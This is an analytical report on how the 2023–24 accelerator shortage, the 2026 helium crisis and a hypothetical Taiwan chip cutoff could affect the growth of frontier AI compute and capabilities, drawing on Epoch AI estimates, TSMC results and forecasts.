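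Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in these data. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a record on the index and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% increase. The two lines fit better than a single line even after a penalty for their extra complexity, and usually did so again when Epoch AI redrew the sample 2,000 times. Epoch AI did not compare them with a curve that steepens gradually.

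Waits for H100s fell to two or three months at almost exactly the estimated date of the speed-up, but chips that reached buyers in April could not have improved models released that month. If hardware caused the speed-up at all, the more likely cause is the much larger deliveries Nvidia made in the second half of 2023, during the shortage. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the speed-up might have come before the shortage was at its worst or months after it eased. On METR's measure, the best estimate of the date is October 2024, and the speed-up is only about 40%.

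The rebound test also depends on what counts as the old rate. If progress had continued from GPT-4 at 8.3 points a year, the frontier would have been at about 140 in December 2024, and o1 was already above that. A rebound should have faded once the frontier passed this trend line. But the frontier reached 154 in November 2025, about six points above the line, and was still rising at the faster rate. This suggests a lasting change rather than a recovery from a temporary shortage.

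But the 8.3 average includes the flat year. The index rose by about 7 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or by about 17 a year if measured from Gopher, a December 2021 DeepMind model that is the earliest in the data. If 17 is the normal rate, 2023 was a severe interruption from which the frontier never fully recovered. Epoch AI warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, and GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 115 to 133. The data are too thin to choose between these rates.

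### What developers said

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the company was so short of GPUs that it would be better off if people used its products less. Later that month Raza Habib, who ran an AI start-up, published notes from a meeting at which Altman said that a lack of GPUs was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. The delayed plans included wider access to a version of GPT-4 that could read longer documents, and a service for customising models. In November OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, for about a month.

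So product features were delayed, would-be subscribers had to wait, and smaller buyers of chips probably fared worse. Large cloud companies accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024, and start-ups and universities had to compete for the remaining chips or rent from those companies. *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (Robison, 2024) reports that demand exceeded supply by so much that Huang had to explain to investors how Nvidia shared out its chips "fairly".

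The clearest case of a chip shortage delaying a major model came later, with GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it. Altman said the company had wanted to include Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, but had run out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands more the following week. Plus subscribers began to get access on 5 March.

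This delay made some customers wait about a week, but it did not slow progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the Capabilities Index, below the 142 of o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Nvidia was also shipping more chips than ever. OpenAI ran out because GPT-4.5 was very large and expensive to run and because the company had gained users faster than it planned for, which can happen at any level of world chip output.

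All these statements are about serving customers, and none mentions OpenAI postponing the training of a frontier model because it could not get chips. This omission is weak evidence that no such delay occurred, since a company has little reason to tell its rivals that its next model is late. The statements do fit the idea that when chips are scarce, developers prioritize training and let their products get worse.

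### The missing comparison

Measuring the shortage's effect would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced in 2023 and 2024 if developers had had all the chips they wanted. The usual substitute is to compare those years with the years before and after. That comparison fails here because OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, only months after supply eased. Faster progress from late 2024 could be due to either the new models or the additional chips.

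Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some reason to credit reasoning models for the faster progress. It tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and was best described by one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. If more plentiful chips had been the main cause, progress in ordinary models should have sped up too. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

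However, the two explanations are hard to separate. Reasoning models use a lot of compute when they answer, and more is needed to improve them with reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error. If H100s had stayed as scarce as they were in 2023, OpenAI might have built reasoning models later or offered them to fewer people.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, fits neither explanation neatly. It was not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 1.3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Yet METR estimated its time horizon at about 19 minutes, more than three times GPT-4's. Better methods must account for most of that gain. Anthropic needed chips for the experiments behind those methods, but nobody outside the company can say whether more chips in 2023 would have produced the methods sooner.

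Comparing companies might be more informative than comparing years. Google designs its own accelerators, so it did not have to wait for Nvidia's, although it also depends on TSMC's packaging. If H100s had been the main limit on progress, Google should have pulled ahead during the shortage. But it set no record on the Capabilities Index between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro took the lead, and OpenAI had regained the lead by September. One company's results are not conclusive, since Google may have been behind for reasons unrelated to chips, but they are evidence against the view that the wait for H100s explains most of the flat year.

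## The helium and chip shortages of 2026

Demand caused the accelerator shortage of 2023 and 2024, without any interruption to production. In 2026, a war closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off about a third of the world's helium, which fabs need, when chipmakers already could not meet demand for AI chips. The strait was still closed in late November, almost nine months later, but no leading-edge fab is known to have cut output for lack of helium.

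### From February to November

Qatar extracts helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, an industrial site that also produces liquefied natural gas (LNG). In 2025 the country produced about 63 million of the world's roughly 190 million cubic metres of helium, according to US Geological Survey figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The helium leaves by ship through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran effectively closed at the end of February 2026.

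On 2 March the state company QatarEnergy stopped production at Ras Laffan after drone attacks, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). Missile strikes on 18 and 19 March damaged the LNG facilities, and QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years. LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026) puts the resulting loss at about 14% of Qatar's helium exports, which is less than 5% of world supply. Most of the remaining loss comes from the blockade and the shutdown. It could end long before the repairs are finished if ships were able to leave, although QatarEnergy has said little about the state of its helium equipment.

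Helium prices rose by 40% to 100% in the first weeks of the war. By October, spot prices, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, had tripled since the war began, according to a former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide quoted in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Taiwan depended on Qatar more heavily than any other major buyer. In 2025 it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, as Hsiao reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, bought 64.7% of its helium there. China then worsened the shortage with a temporary export ban. By mid-July the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026),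 in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

Talks on reopening the strait were still going on in November. Daily Tribune's *Hormuz crisis drives global energy supply shock* (2026), published on 24 November, describes the strait as blockaded and reports that Gulf producers are planning new oil pipelines to bypass it, which would not help the helium supply.

### What a fab does with helium

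Helium conducts heat well and does not react with other chemicals. Fabs use it to cool extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and to keep wafers at an exact temperature while machines fire atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. It also carries reactive chemicals into the chambers where machines deposit thin films on the wafer. Technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment because its atoms are small enough to slip through microscopic holes.

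Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, told CBS News that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium and that without it everything would shut down. Substitutes are prohibitively expensive. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, the physicist Moses Chan says that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

Early forecasts of the helium shortage were alarming, but they took too little account of which users would go without. In March Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were weeks away from feeling the shortage. The forecasts were right that fabs cannot make chips without helium, but a fall of a third in world supply does not mean that every user gets a third less.

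### Who went without

The helium market had some spare capacity before the war. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* cites an estimate that the world could produce 207 million cubic metres a year, against demand of 176 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, capacity would be 144 million, 18% less than demand. If producers elsewhere could not use their spare capacity, the shortfall would be nearer 28%.

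Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, or some 38 million cubic metres a year. Countries other than Qatar were producing more than three times that amount, not counting any spare capacity. So there was enough helium for every fab, provided other users gave some up and suppliers could get it to Asia.

Helium was hard to transport. About 200 of the special containers that carry it as a liquid were stuck around the strait when the war began, and moving them to other routes could take months, according to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026). A container keeps helium liquid for only 35 to 40 days. In early March, the consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could also take months (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip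 supply chain on a two-week clock*).

Helium stocks covered the gap. On 16 April, TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it had safety stocks of helium and bought from several suppliers in different regions, so it expected no near-term effect on its operations. It did not say in its prepared remarks how large the stocks were. The claim about different regions is a little hard to reconcile with Taiwan's 88% reliance on Qatar, but perhaps TSMC depended on Qatar less than other Taiwanese buyers did.

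American helium then replaced much of what Taiwan had lost. US exports rose by 70% after the war began, and some suppliers drew on reserves in salt caverns. The US government could add little helium of its own because it had sold the Federal Helium Reserve in 2024.

Recycling also helped. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026), so it has to buy only 10 to 20 cubic metres for every 100 it uses, and a given stock lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. But TSMC presumably had most of its recycling equipment before the war. If so, its purchases from Qatar were already what it needed after recycling, and it still had to replace them. A fab that raised its recovery rate from 80% to 90% during the shortage would halve the amount it had to buy, but few fabs could install the equipment within weeks.

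Finally, chipmakers could afford higher helium prices. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, and GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by only about half a percentage point. Users with less money did worse. Joe Sachleben's laboratory at the University of Chicago uses helium to cool the magnets in its drug-research machines. A supplier offered the laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, so it had to choose which machines to give up. Its backup supplier later warned that it was about to run out as well. Chipmakers also faced some rationing. One of Polar's three suppliers limited its deliveries, but Polar still had the other two.

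### Whether any leading-edge fab cut output

Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. He had predicted little effect in March, so he was not a neutral judge. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) said that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. None of this is strong evidence by itself, because companies have good reason to keep quiet about their problems.

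TSMC's sales are better evidence. Its revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $46.7 billion in the third, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). In April the company expected revenue to grow by more than 30% for the year. By October it expected about 44%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

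One month does look weak. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue in April was 1.1% lower than in March and only 17.5% higher than a year before. If a lack of helium had caused this, sales should have got worse as stocks ran down. They got better. TSMC (2026) gives figures to the end of July from which one can calculate that revenue from May to July was about 46% higher than in the same months of 2025. (These monthly figures are in New Taiwan dollars, and changes in the exchange rate exaggerate the growth somewhat.)

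Higher prices can raise revenue even when fewer chips are made. But TSMC's gross margin barely changed, from 66.2% in the first quarter to 66.4% in the third, so its production costs rose nearly as fast as its revenue, by about 29% in six months. Output grew by less than that because newer chips cost more to make, but these figures are still very hard to reconcile with idle fabs.

The helium shortage may have reduced chip output slightly. TSMC might, for example, have made 2% more chips with plentiful helium. But at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing capacity, 2% is only about eight days' growth.

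Other inputs were also at risk. Taiwan uses imported LNG to generate electricity, and TSMC said in April that the government had secured enough until at least May. South Korea's trade ministry began checking supplies of 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment that came largely from the Middle East. One was bromine, and South Korea bought 90% of its supply from Israel. TSMC's record third quarter suggests that Taiwan's power supply held up.

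### A shortage caused by demand

Buyers of AI chips already faced a shortage for reasons that had little to do with the Gulf. CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing, and expected this to last at least another year. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include the newest accelerators, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year they were running at full capacity, and TSMC sometimes delayed maintenance to run machines beyond their planned capacity. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all of a fab in Arizona that TSMC had not begun to build.

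Memory was also in short supply. Some prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025. High-bandwidth memory also uses DRAM but takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, so when memory makers produce more of it for AI, they can make much less for everyone else. CNAS reports forecasts that sales of personal computers would shrink by 11% in 2026 and smartphones by 13%. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

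In April, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thought chip supply would catch up with demand in 2027, but in June he told shareholders that it would fall short for "several years", according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for 'years', TSMC CEO warns*. The next day, the Taipei Times article *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reported that TSMC was also short of chipmaking machines because their manufacturers could not get enough components. TSMC raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July, and by October it had nearly 25 construction projects under way. These include an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

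Rental prices point to a real shortage. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though newer designs have long since overtaken it and old chips normally get cheaper. Some of the unmet demand may again come from buyers ordering more than they need, and Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last.

Financial Express says the helium crisis "further strained hardware availability", but it gives no figures, and TSMC's results show no sign of this. The long waits for AI chips in 2026 are poor evidence that the loss of helium reduced supply, because TSMC was running at full capacity and buyers wanted more.

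### The effect on frontier AI

The supply of AI chips kept growing quickly. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators, rose by about 45% from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, while its revenue from smartphone chips rose by about 5%. Computing capacity grew faster than revenue because new accelerators do more work per wafer. CNAS estimates that AI computing output is growing more than threefold a year, somewhat faster than Epoch AI estimates.

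Google's large TPU shipments in the third quarter came during the shortage, and Google had wanted more. Analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because TSMC could not package enough chips. At 2.5-fold annual growth, losing a quarter of planned output amounts to a delay of just under four months. Across the industry, growth in new computing capacity had not clearly slowed by October, so the installed base kept growing.

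Developers felt the shortage. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times in March. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much compute they had, and that dividing it up caused the company's most intense internal discussions. OpenAI's complaints in 2023 were about serving customers, but Brockman's remarks suggest that a lack of chips was also delaying some research. They do not show how much faster the research would have gone with more chips.

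The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot yet show whether the shortages slowed frontier AI, because the models released in 2026 were trained mostly on chips that TSMC made before the strait closed. A fall in production in the spring would have mainly affected models released in 2027. Production seems not to have fallen, so there is no reason to expect the helium shock to show up in the index at all. The shortage caused by demand might show up, but only as slower growth than developers had hoped for.

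### Which buffers would have had to fail

A shock to an input becomes a chip supply shock only if fabs make fewer chips as a result. In 2026, chip production had several buffers against the loss of helium, and more than one of them would have had to fail before output fell.

Fabs were probably most at risk in the spring, when they had lost their main supplier and American helium was still on its way. If stocks had been smaller, or if distributors had taken several more months to find containers and approve new sources, some Asian fabs could have run out even though the world had enough helium for them.

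American supply is now the most important buffer. The United States produced about 81 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, most of it at a single plant in Wyoming. If American helium had disappeared along with Qatar's, the rest of the world would have been left with about 46 million cubic metres, only slightly more than chipmakers use. Almost every other user would have had to give up helium to keep all the fabs running. An export ban would cut off the whole American supply to fabs in Asia, while an accident in Wyoming would remove only part of it. China's temporary ban shows that governments are willing to impose one. In October, the US Department of Energy said it would add helium to its list of critical materials.

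Chipmakers would also have run short of helium if it had stopped going to the highest bidders. Hospitals need helium for MRI scanners, and arms makers need it too. The Pentagon has asked some contractors to quadruple their capacity to produce certain weapons. In a longer or wider war, governments might well reserve helium for these uses and leave chipmakers the rest.

A sudden loss of DRAM or extreme ultraviolet machines would reduce chip output sooner than the loss of helium did, because there is less supply to divert from other users. Chipmakers could take helium from laboratories and other users because they accounted for only a fifth of demand. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so AI companies have much less to gain by outbidding other buyers, and long-term contracts mean that some memory is not for sale at any price. Extreme ultraviolet machines have no users outside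 the chip industry.

If the fabs themselves stopped, helium stocks would be useless, and AI companies could bid only for chips that already existed.

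## A cutoff of Taiwan's leading-edge chips

TSMC's fabs kept running after the loss of Qatar's helium. A war or blockade could stop them, and no other company could quickly replace their output. Frontier developers would have to manage with the accelerators they already had, the few that fabs elsewhere could make, and any they could take from other users. Estimates of how long this would last range from 20 months to about 15 years.

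### The first six months

If TSMC's fabs and packaging lines in Taiwan stopped overnight, half-made wafers and dies waiting for packaging would be stuck on the island. Accelerators that had already left would still go to server builders and then to data centres. A war could delay some of these too, because Hon Hai and Wistron, two of the server builders listed in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), are Taiwanese.

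For a few months after a cutoff, operators would still be installing chips they had already received. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by late that year.

Compute in use would keep growing as planned until the chips already awaiting installation ran out. A developer would see no shortfall in its own data centres for between six weeks and six months, although the price of renting compute would probably rise on the first day. Other chip users have similar reserves. According to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, many of the biggest American technology companies have enough chips to operate for several months.

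After that, the installed base would stop growing and would slowly shrink as chips failed. Failures would matter more than they do today because no replacements would be coming.

### What other fabs could make

Leading-edge logic dies and advanced packaging would be missing. Memory and lithography machines would still be available from outside Taiwan, and Japan is a leading source of blank wafers and chemicals.

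TSMC's fab in Arizona is the closest substitute. It was already producing chips in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025), and TSMC planned to open another there sooner than expected and to make more advanced chips in Japan. But dies from Arizona add nothing to AI compute unless someone outside Taiwan can package them. The fab might also struggle without help from Taiwan, because much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in what a small number of its engineers know (*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*).

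Samsung makes leading-edge logic and memory, and Intel is trying to make more chips for outside customers, but neither could start producing Nvidia's designs right away. Nvidia would first have to win capacity from existing customers, then rework each design to suit the new fab's process, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and get through a period in which many chips come out faulty. Phone and computer makers would want the same production lines, since TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025 from chips of 7 nanometres and below. AI companies could probably outbid many of them, as they did for memory in 2026.

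Fabs with older equipment are a poor fallback. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason suggest that training a model on chips from older production lines could cost up to 10 or 20 times as much.

Even a fairly successful switch would do little to restore growth. When the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, annualized output at any moment is about 92% of the existing stock. If fabs outside Taiwan maintained a tenth of that output, the stock would grow by about 9% in the first year instead of 150%.

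### How long the fabs would be gone

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites another report's estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Matching TSMC's technology is easier than replacing its output, but even that would leave little time for construction. According to Epoch AI, a major fab upgrade takes two years, including a wait of 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines. That wait assumes an ordinary queue. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC owns half of all ASML machines in use, so replacing them would mean building as many as all other chipmakers have combined. Twenty months is plausible for one rival to get one good production line running, if it already has the building, the staff and a place in the queue.

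Building a new fab takes longer: three to five years according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and four to five according to Epoch AI. Construction takes up about three years of that at TSMC's Arizona site, and it averaged two and a half years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020. Permits can add years more. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years in the 2010s, but a government could waive them in a crisis.

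Governments would find it harder to speed up the training of skilled workers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of them limits how far production can expand by 2034, although they still think a large expansion is plausible. A rebuilding effort without Taiwan's engineers would run into that limit sooner.

Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at the government bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs, thought a single missile could stop iPhone production for about three years and cut world output by 6% to 10%. The three-year estimate falls between those for upgrading a fab and building a new one. TSMC also has fabs elsewhere in Taiwan, so the researcher seems to have assumed that these could not take over the work.

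The 15-year figure comes from a discussion, also cited in the forum post, that predicts world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s. It assumes that Taiwan's whole chip industry disappears, including suppliers and expertise, and that other countries must rebuild all of it. It also covers every kind of microprocessor, but AI companies would be among the highest bidders for the remaining supply. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Fifteen years is also long enough to build three generations of fabs one after another, so the estimate looks too pessimistic for AI chips unless the war also destroyed fabs in South Korea or cut off the toolmakers.

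Whether Taiwan's own fabs could reopen depends on how the cutoff happened. After a blockade, the buildings, machines and staff would still be there, and production might resume within months of shipping restarting. After an invasion, even an occupied fab undamaged by the fighting could produce very little. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its fabs and think an evacuation of key engineers unlikely, but they consider quiet sabotage of the equipment more credible. Advanced lithography machines also need constant attention from skilled technicians.

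### Two lost years

A halt can do lasting damage in two ways. Growth in compute may return to its old rate while the stock stays below the old trend (a level effect), or growth may stay slower, so that the gap keeps widening (a growth-rate effect).

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but it was still catching up with the 2023 surge in sales. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate, and a two-year halt would leave the stock a factor of 6.25 (2.5²) below trend. If the stock doubled every six months, which is faster than its actual growth, the same halt would leave it a factor of 16 below trend.

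Once the fabs restart, if the stock grows *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years it would be smaller than the old trend by a factor of 6.25 × (2.5/*g*)^*t*. The table shows this factor.

| Growth after the restart | At the restart | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, as before | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Fourfold a year | 6.3 | 2.4 | about 1 |
| Twofold a year for good | 6.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

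In the first case, the world permanently reaches every level of compute two years late. With fourfold growth, which would require new fabs and Taiwan's old ones to run at the same time, it catches up about four years after the restart. With twofold growth, the delay lengthens from two years to three by the fourth year after the restart, and to four by about the eighth. Investors might cause this slower growth if they decided that Asia was no longer a safe place to build fabs and paid for more expensive ones elsewhere.

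Surviving production would narrow the gap, but not by much. If fabs outside Taiwan kept making a tenth of the old output for the two years, the stock would be 5.3 times below trend at the restart, or 4.6 times below if they made a fifth.

The size of the gap also depends on a growth trend that may not last even without a shock. If the stock would only have doubled each year anyway, two lost years would leave it at a quarter of trend, and twofold growth afterwards would be normal, not a sign of lasting damage. The delay would be two years at either growth rate, so time is a more reliable measure of the loss than the ratio. The ratio also rises steeply with the longer recovery estimates. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 20-month halt leaves the stock 4.6 times below trend, and a halt of four and a half years leaves it 62 times below. For 15 years the formula gives almost a million, mainly because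 it assumes growth that nobody could have kept up for that long.

### Putting every chip into one training run

A flat stock of chips does not immediately limit the largest training run, because that run normally uses only part of a developer's compute. If the run uses 10% to 20%, devoting all of the developer's compute to it would make it 5 to 10 times as large. That equals 14 to 20 months of growth if the largest run doubles in size every six months.

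A six-month doubling time is about right for a leading developer's compute, though too short for the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown slightly faster, at roughly fivefold a year. Using that rate would shorten the figures given in months by about a seventh.

The assumed share of 10% to 20% has some support. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of final runs from the number of calculations each released model needed, the chips' speed and efficiency, and the price of renting them. It then compares that cost with each company's total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Without its Hailuo family of models, MiniMax's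 share falls to about 12%. If each company gave all its R&D compute to final runs, those runs would be about 10, 8 and 4 times as large, equivalent to 20, 18 and 13 months of growth in training compute.

The largest run could gain even more, because these shares cover all the final runs in a year. But they are shares of a year's spending, not of the chips in use at one moment, so the tenfold gain already includes longer runs. For example, a run that uses 40% of a developer's chips for three months takes up 10% of the year's chip time. Giving it all the chips would make it two and a half times as large, and running it for the whole year would make it four times larger again.

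Denain and Wu warn that final runs perform more than 10% of the actual calculations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. This does not reduce the possible gain, because chips moved from experiments to a final run would work at the final run's higher efficiency.

As a rough check, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each performed 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in training, together they would perform about 4.5 × 10^27 in 100 days. That is nine times the estimated size of the training run for Grok 4, the largest known. Half the fleet, roughly the share OpenAI gave to R&D in 2025, could do a run four and a half times as large as Grok 4's in the same 100 days.

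### What concentration would cost

No developer keeps all its chips in one place. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the company's total. A training run on all of Anthropic's chips would need to exchange data constantly between distant sites and combine chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which run different software. Using one site would avoid both problems but leave more than half of the compute unused. Larger sites may not remove this limit. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slightly slower than OpenAI's fleet grew.

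The developer would also have to stop most of its experiments. Epoch AI explains that experiments normally use more compute than final runs because testing whether a new method still works at larger scale takes a lot of it. Without those experiments, the developer would start its largest run ever with little idea of which new methods were safe to include. It would probably use a recipe it already trusted, because a failure would waste months of its entire fleet's compute. The next run would be even harder, since the developer would have no spare chips to add and few new research results to draw on.

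Developers that used fewer chips to serve customers would lose revenue they need. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep paying for their chips, nearly all of which they rent. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors covered the difference when AI was growing quickly, but they might be less willing to fund a company that had turned away customers during a war.

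A partial move is more realistic but gains less time. If a developer split its compute evenly between R&D and customers, moving half of the customers' share to R&D would increase R&D compute by 50%, worth about three and a half months. Some of the chips that run a developer's models are also outside its control. Microsoft, for example, ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on additional compute equal to perhaps a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may have had no say over how Microsoft used it.

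### Other people's chips

Developers could also rent chips from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to Anthropic's end-2025 compute, equal to two months' growth if compute quadruples every year. Rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026, and they would rise much further in a cutoff.

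The five largest frontier developers had 38% to 51% of the AI compute in use at the end of 2025. Starting from that share, they could keep up fourfold annual growth for only six to eight months by taking chips from everyone else. They would probably run out of chips to take sooner now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry.

A merger would concentrate chips without adding to the total. The five fleets together were 3.5 times as large as OpenAI's. A government could go further by requisitioning chips, and would have to deal with only a few large owners. If the United States had put all the AI compute in the country into one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had about 6.6 times as much as OpenAI.

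| Step | Compute gained | Worth, at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives all its R&D compute to final runs (2024 shares) | 10 times | 20 months |
| MiniMax does the same | 4.4 times | 13 months |
| A developer moves half its customers' chips to R&D | 1.5 times | 3.5 months |
| The five largest developers merge | 3.5 times OpenAI's | 11 months |
| The United States requisitions all its AI compute | 6.6 times OpenAI's | 16 months |
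| The five developers take all the compute they lack | 2 to 2.6 times | 6 to 8 months |

Requisition could equally leave frontier AI with fewer chips. In the fictional scenario *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan, TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, and the American president limits the leading AI company's share of chips to leave enough for other uses. That response is plausible. A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry predicted that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to World Trade Scanner. A government facing a slump that large might care more about keeping banks and hospitals running than about the next AI model.

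When a developer combines independent steps from the table, their gains multiply and the months of growth they equal add up. Suppose a developer triples the share of R&D compute that goes to its largest run, moves half of its customers' chips to R&D, and rents enough chips to expand its total by a quarter. Its largest run would be 5.6 times as large, equal to about 15 months of growth. After a two-year halt, that run would be nine months behind where it would have been without the halt.

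At the extreme, a single developer could take all the world's AI chips, stop serving customers and cancel its experiments. If it started from OpenAI's position at the end of 2025, and final runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, it could increase the compute for final runs about 190-fold. That equals slightly less than four years of growth, which is shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of the time needed to build a new leading-edge fab.

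### Forecasts that price in a war

Most published AI forecasts leave out a war over Taiwan or include one only as a reaction to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes this because China might well act for reasons unrelated to AI.

An early exception was *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a forecasting contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary conditions and got a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. One condition was that no war would derail progress, which they put at 70%. They expected the danger of war to rise as AI improved, because countries falling behind might attack. They also thought that if Taiwan were invaded, sanctions alone would shut down most AI chip production,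 even without a wider war.

One critic thought their estimate relied too much on TSMC, since Samsung seemed only about one generation behind it and Intel about two. They replied that losing TSMC would delay advanced AI by a few years, not make it impossible. If such AI would otherwise arrive in the last five or ten years before 2043, that delay would have roughly an even chance of pushing it past the deadline. The 30% therefore depends partly on the deadline and is not the chance that war stops AI. The risk of war also explains little of their low total estimate, which would rise from 0.4% to only about 0.6% without it.

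They thought Nvidia could not have outbid Apple for Samsung's production lines in 2023. By 2035 it might have the money but already be using Samsung's lines as well as TSMC's, leaving no spare capacity to move production to. The 2026 shortage has brought that problem closer.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes war games in which players act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to a military seizure of TSMC's fabs. This set Western AI companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. The games show that players thinking about AI find such an attack plausible, but they cannot show how likely it is. They may also understate how hard it would be to restart the fabs, which depend heavily on foreign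 suppliers and willing engineers.

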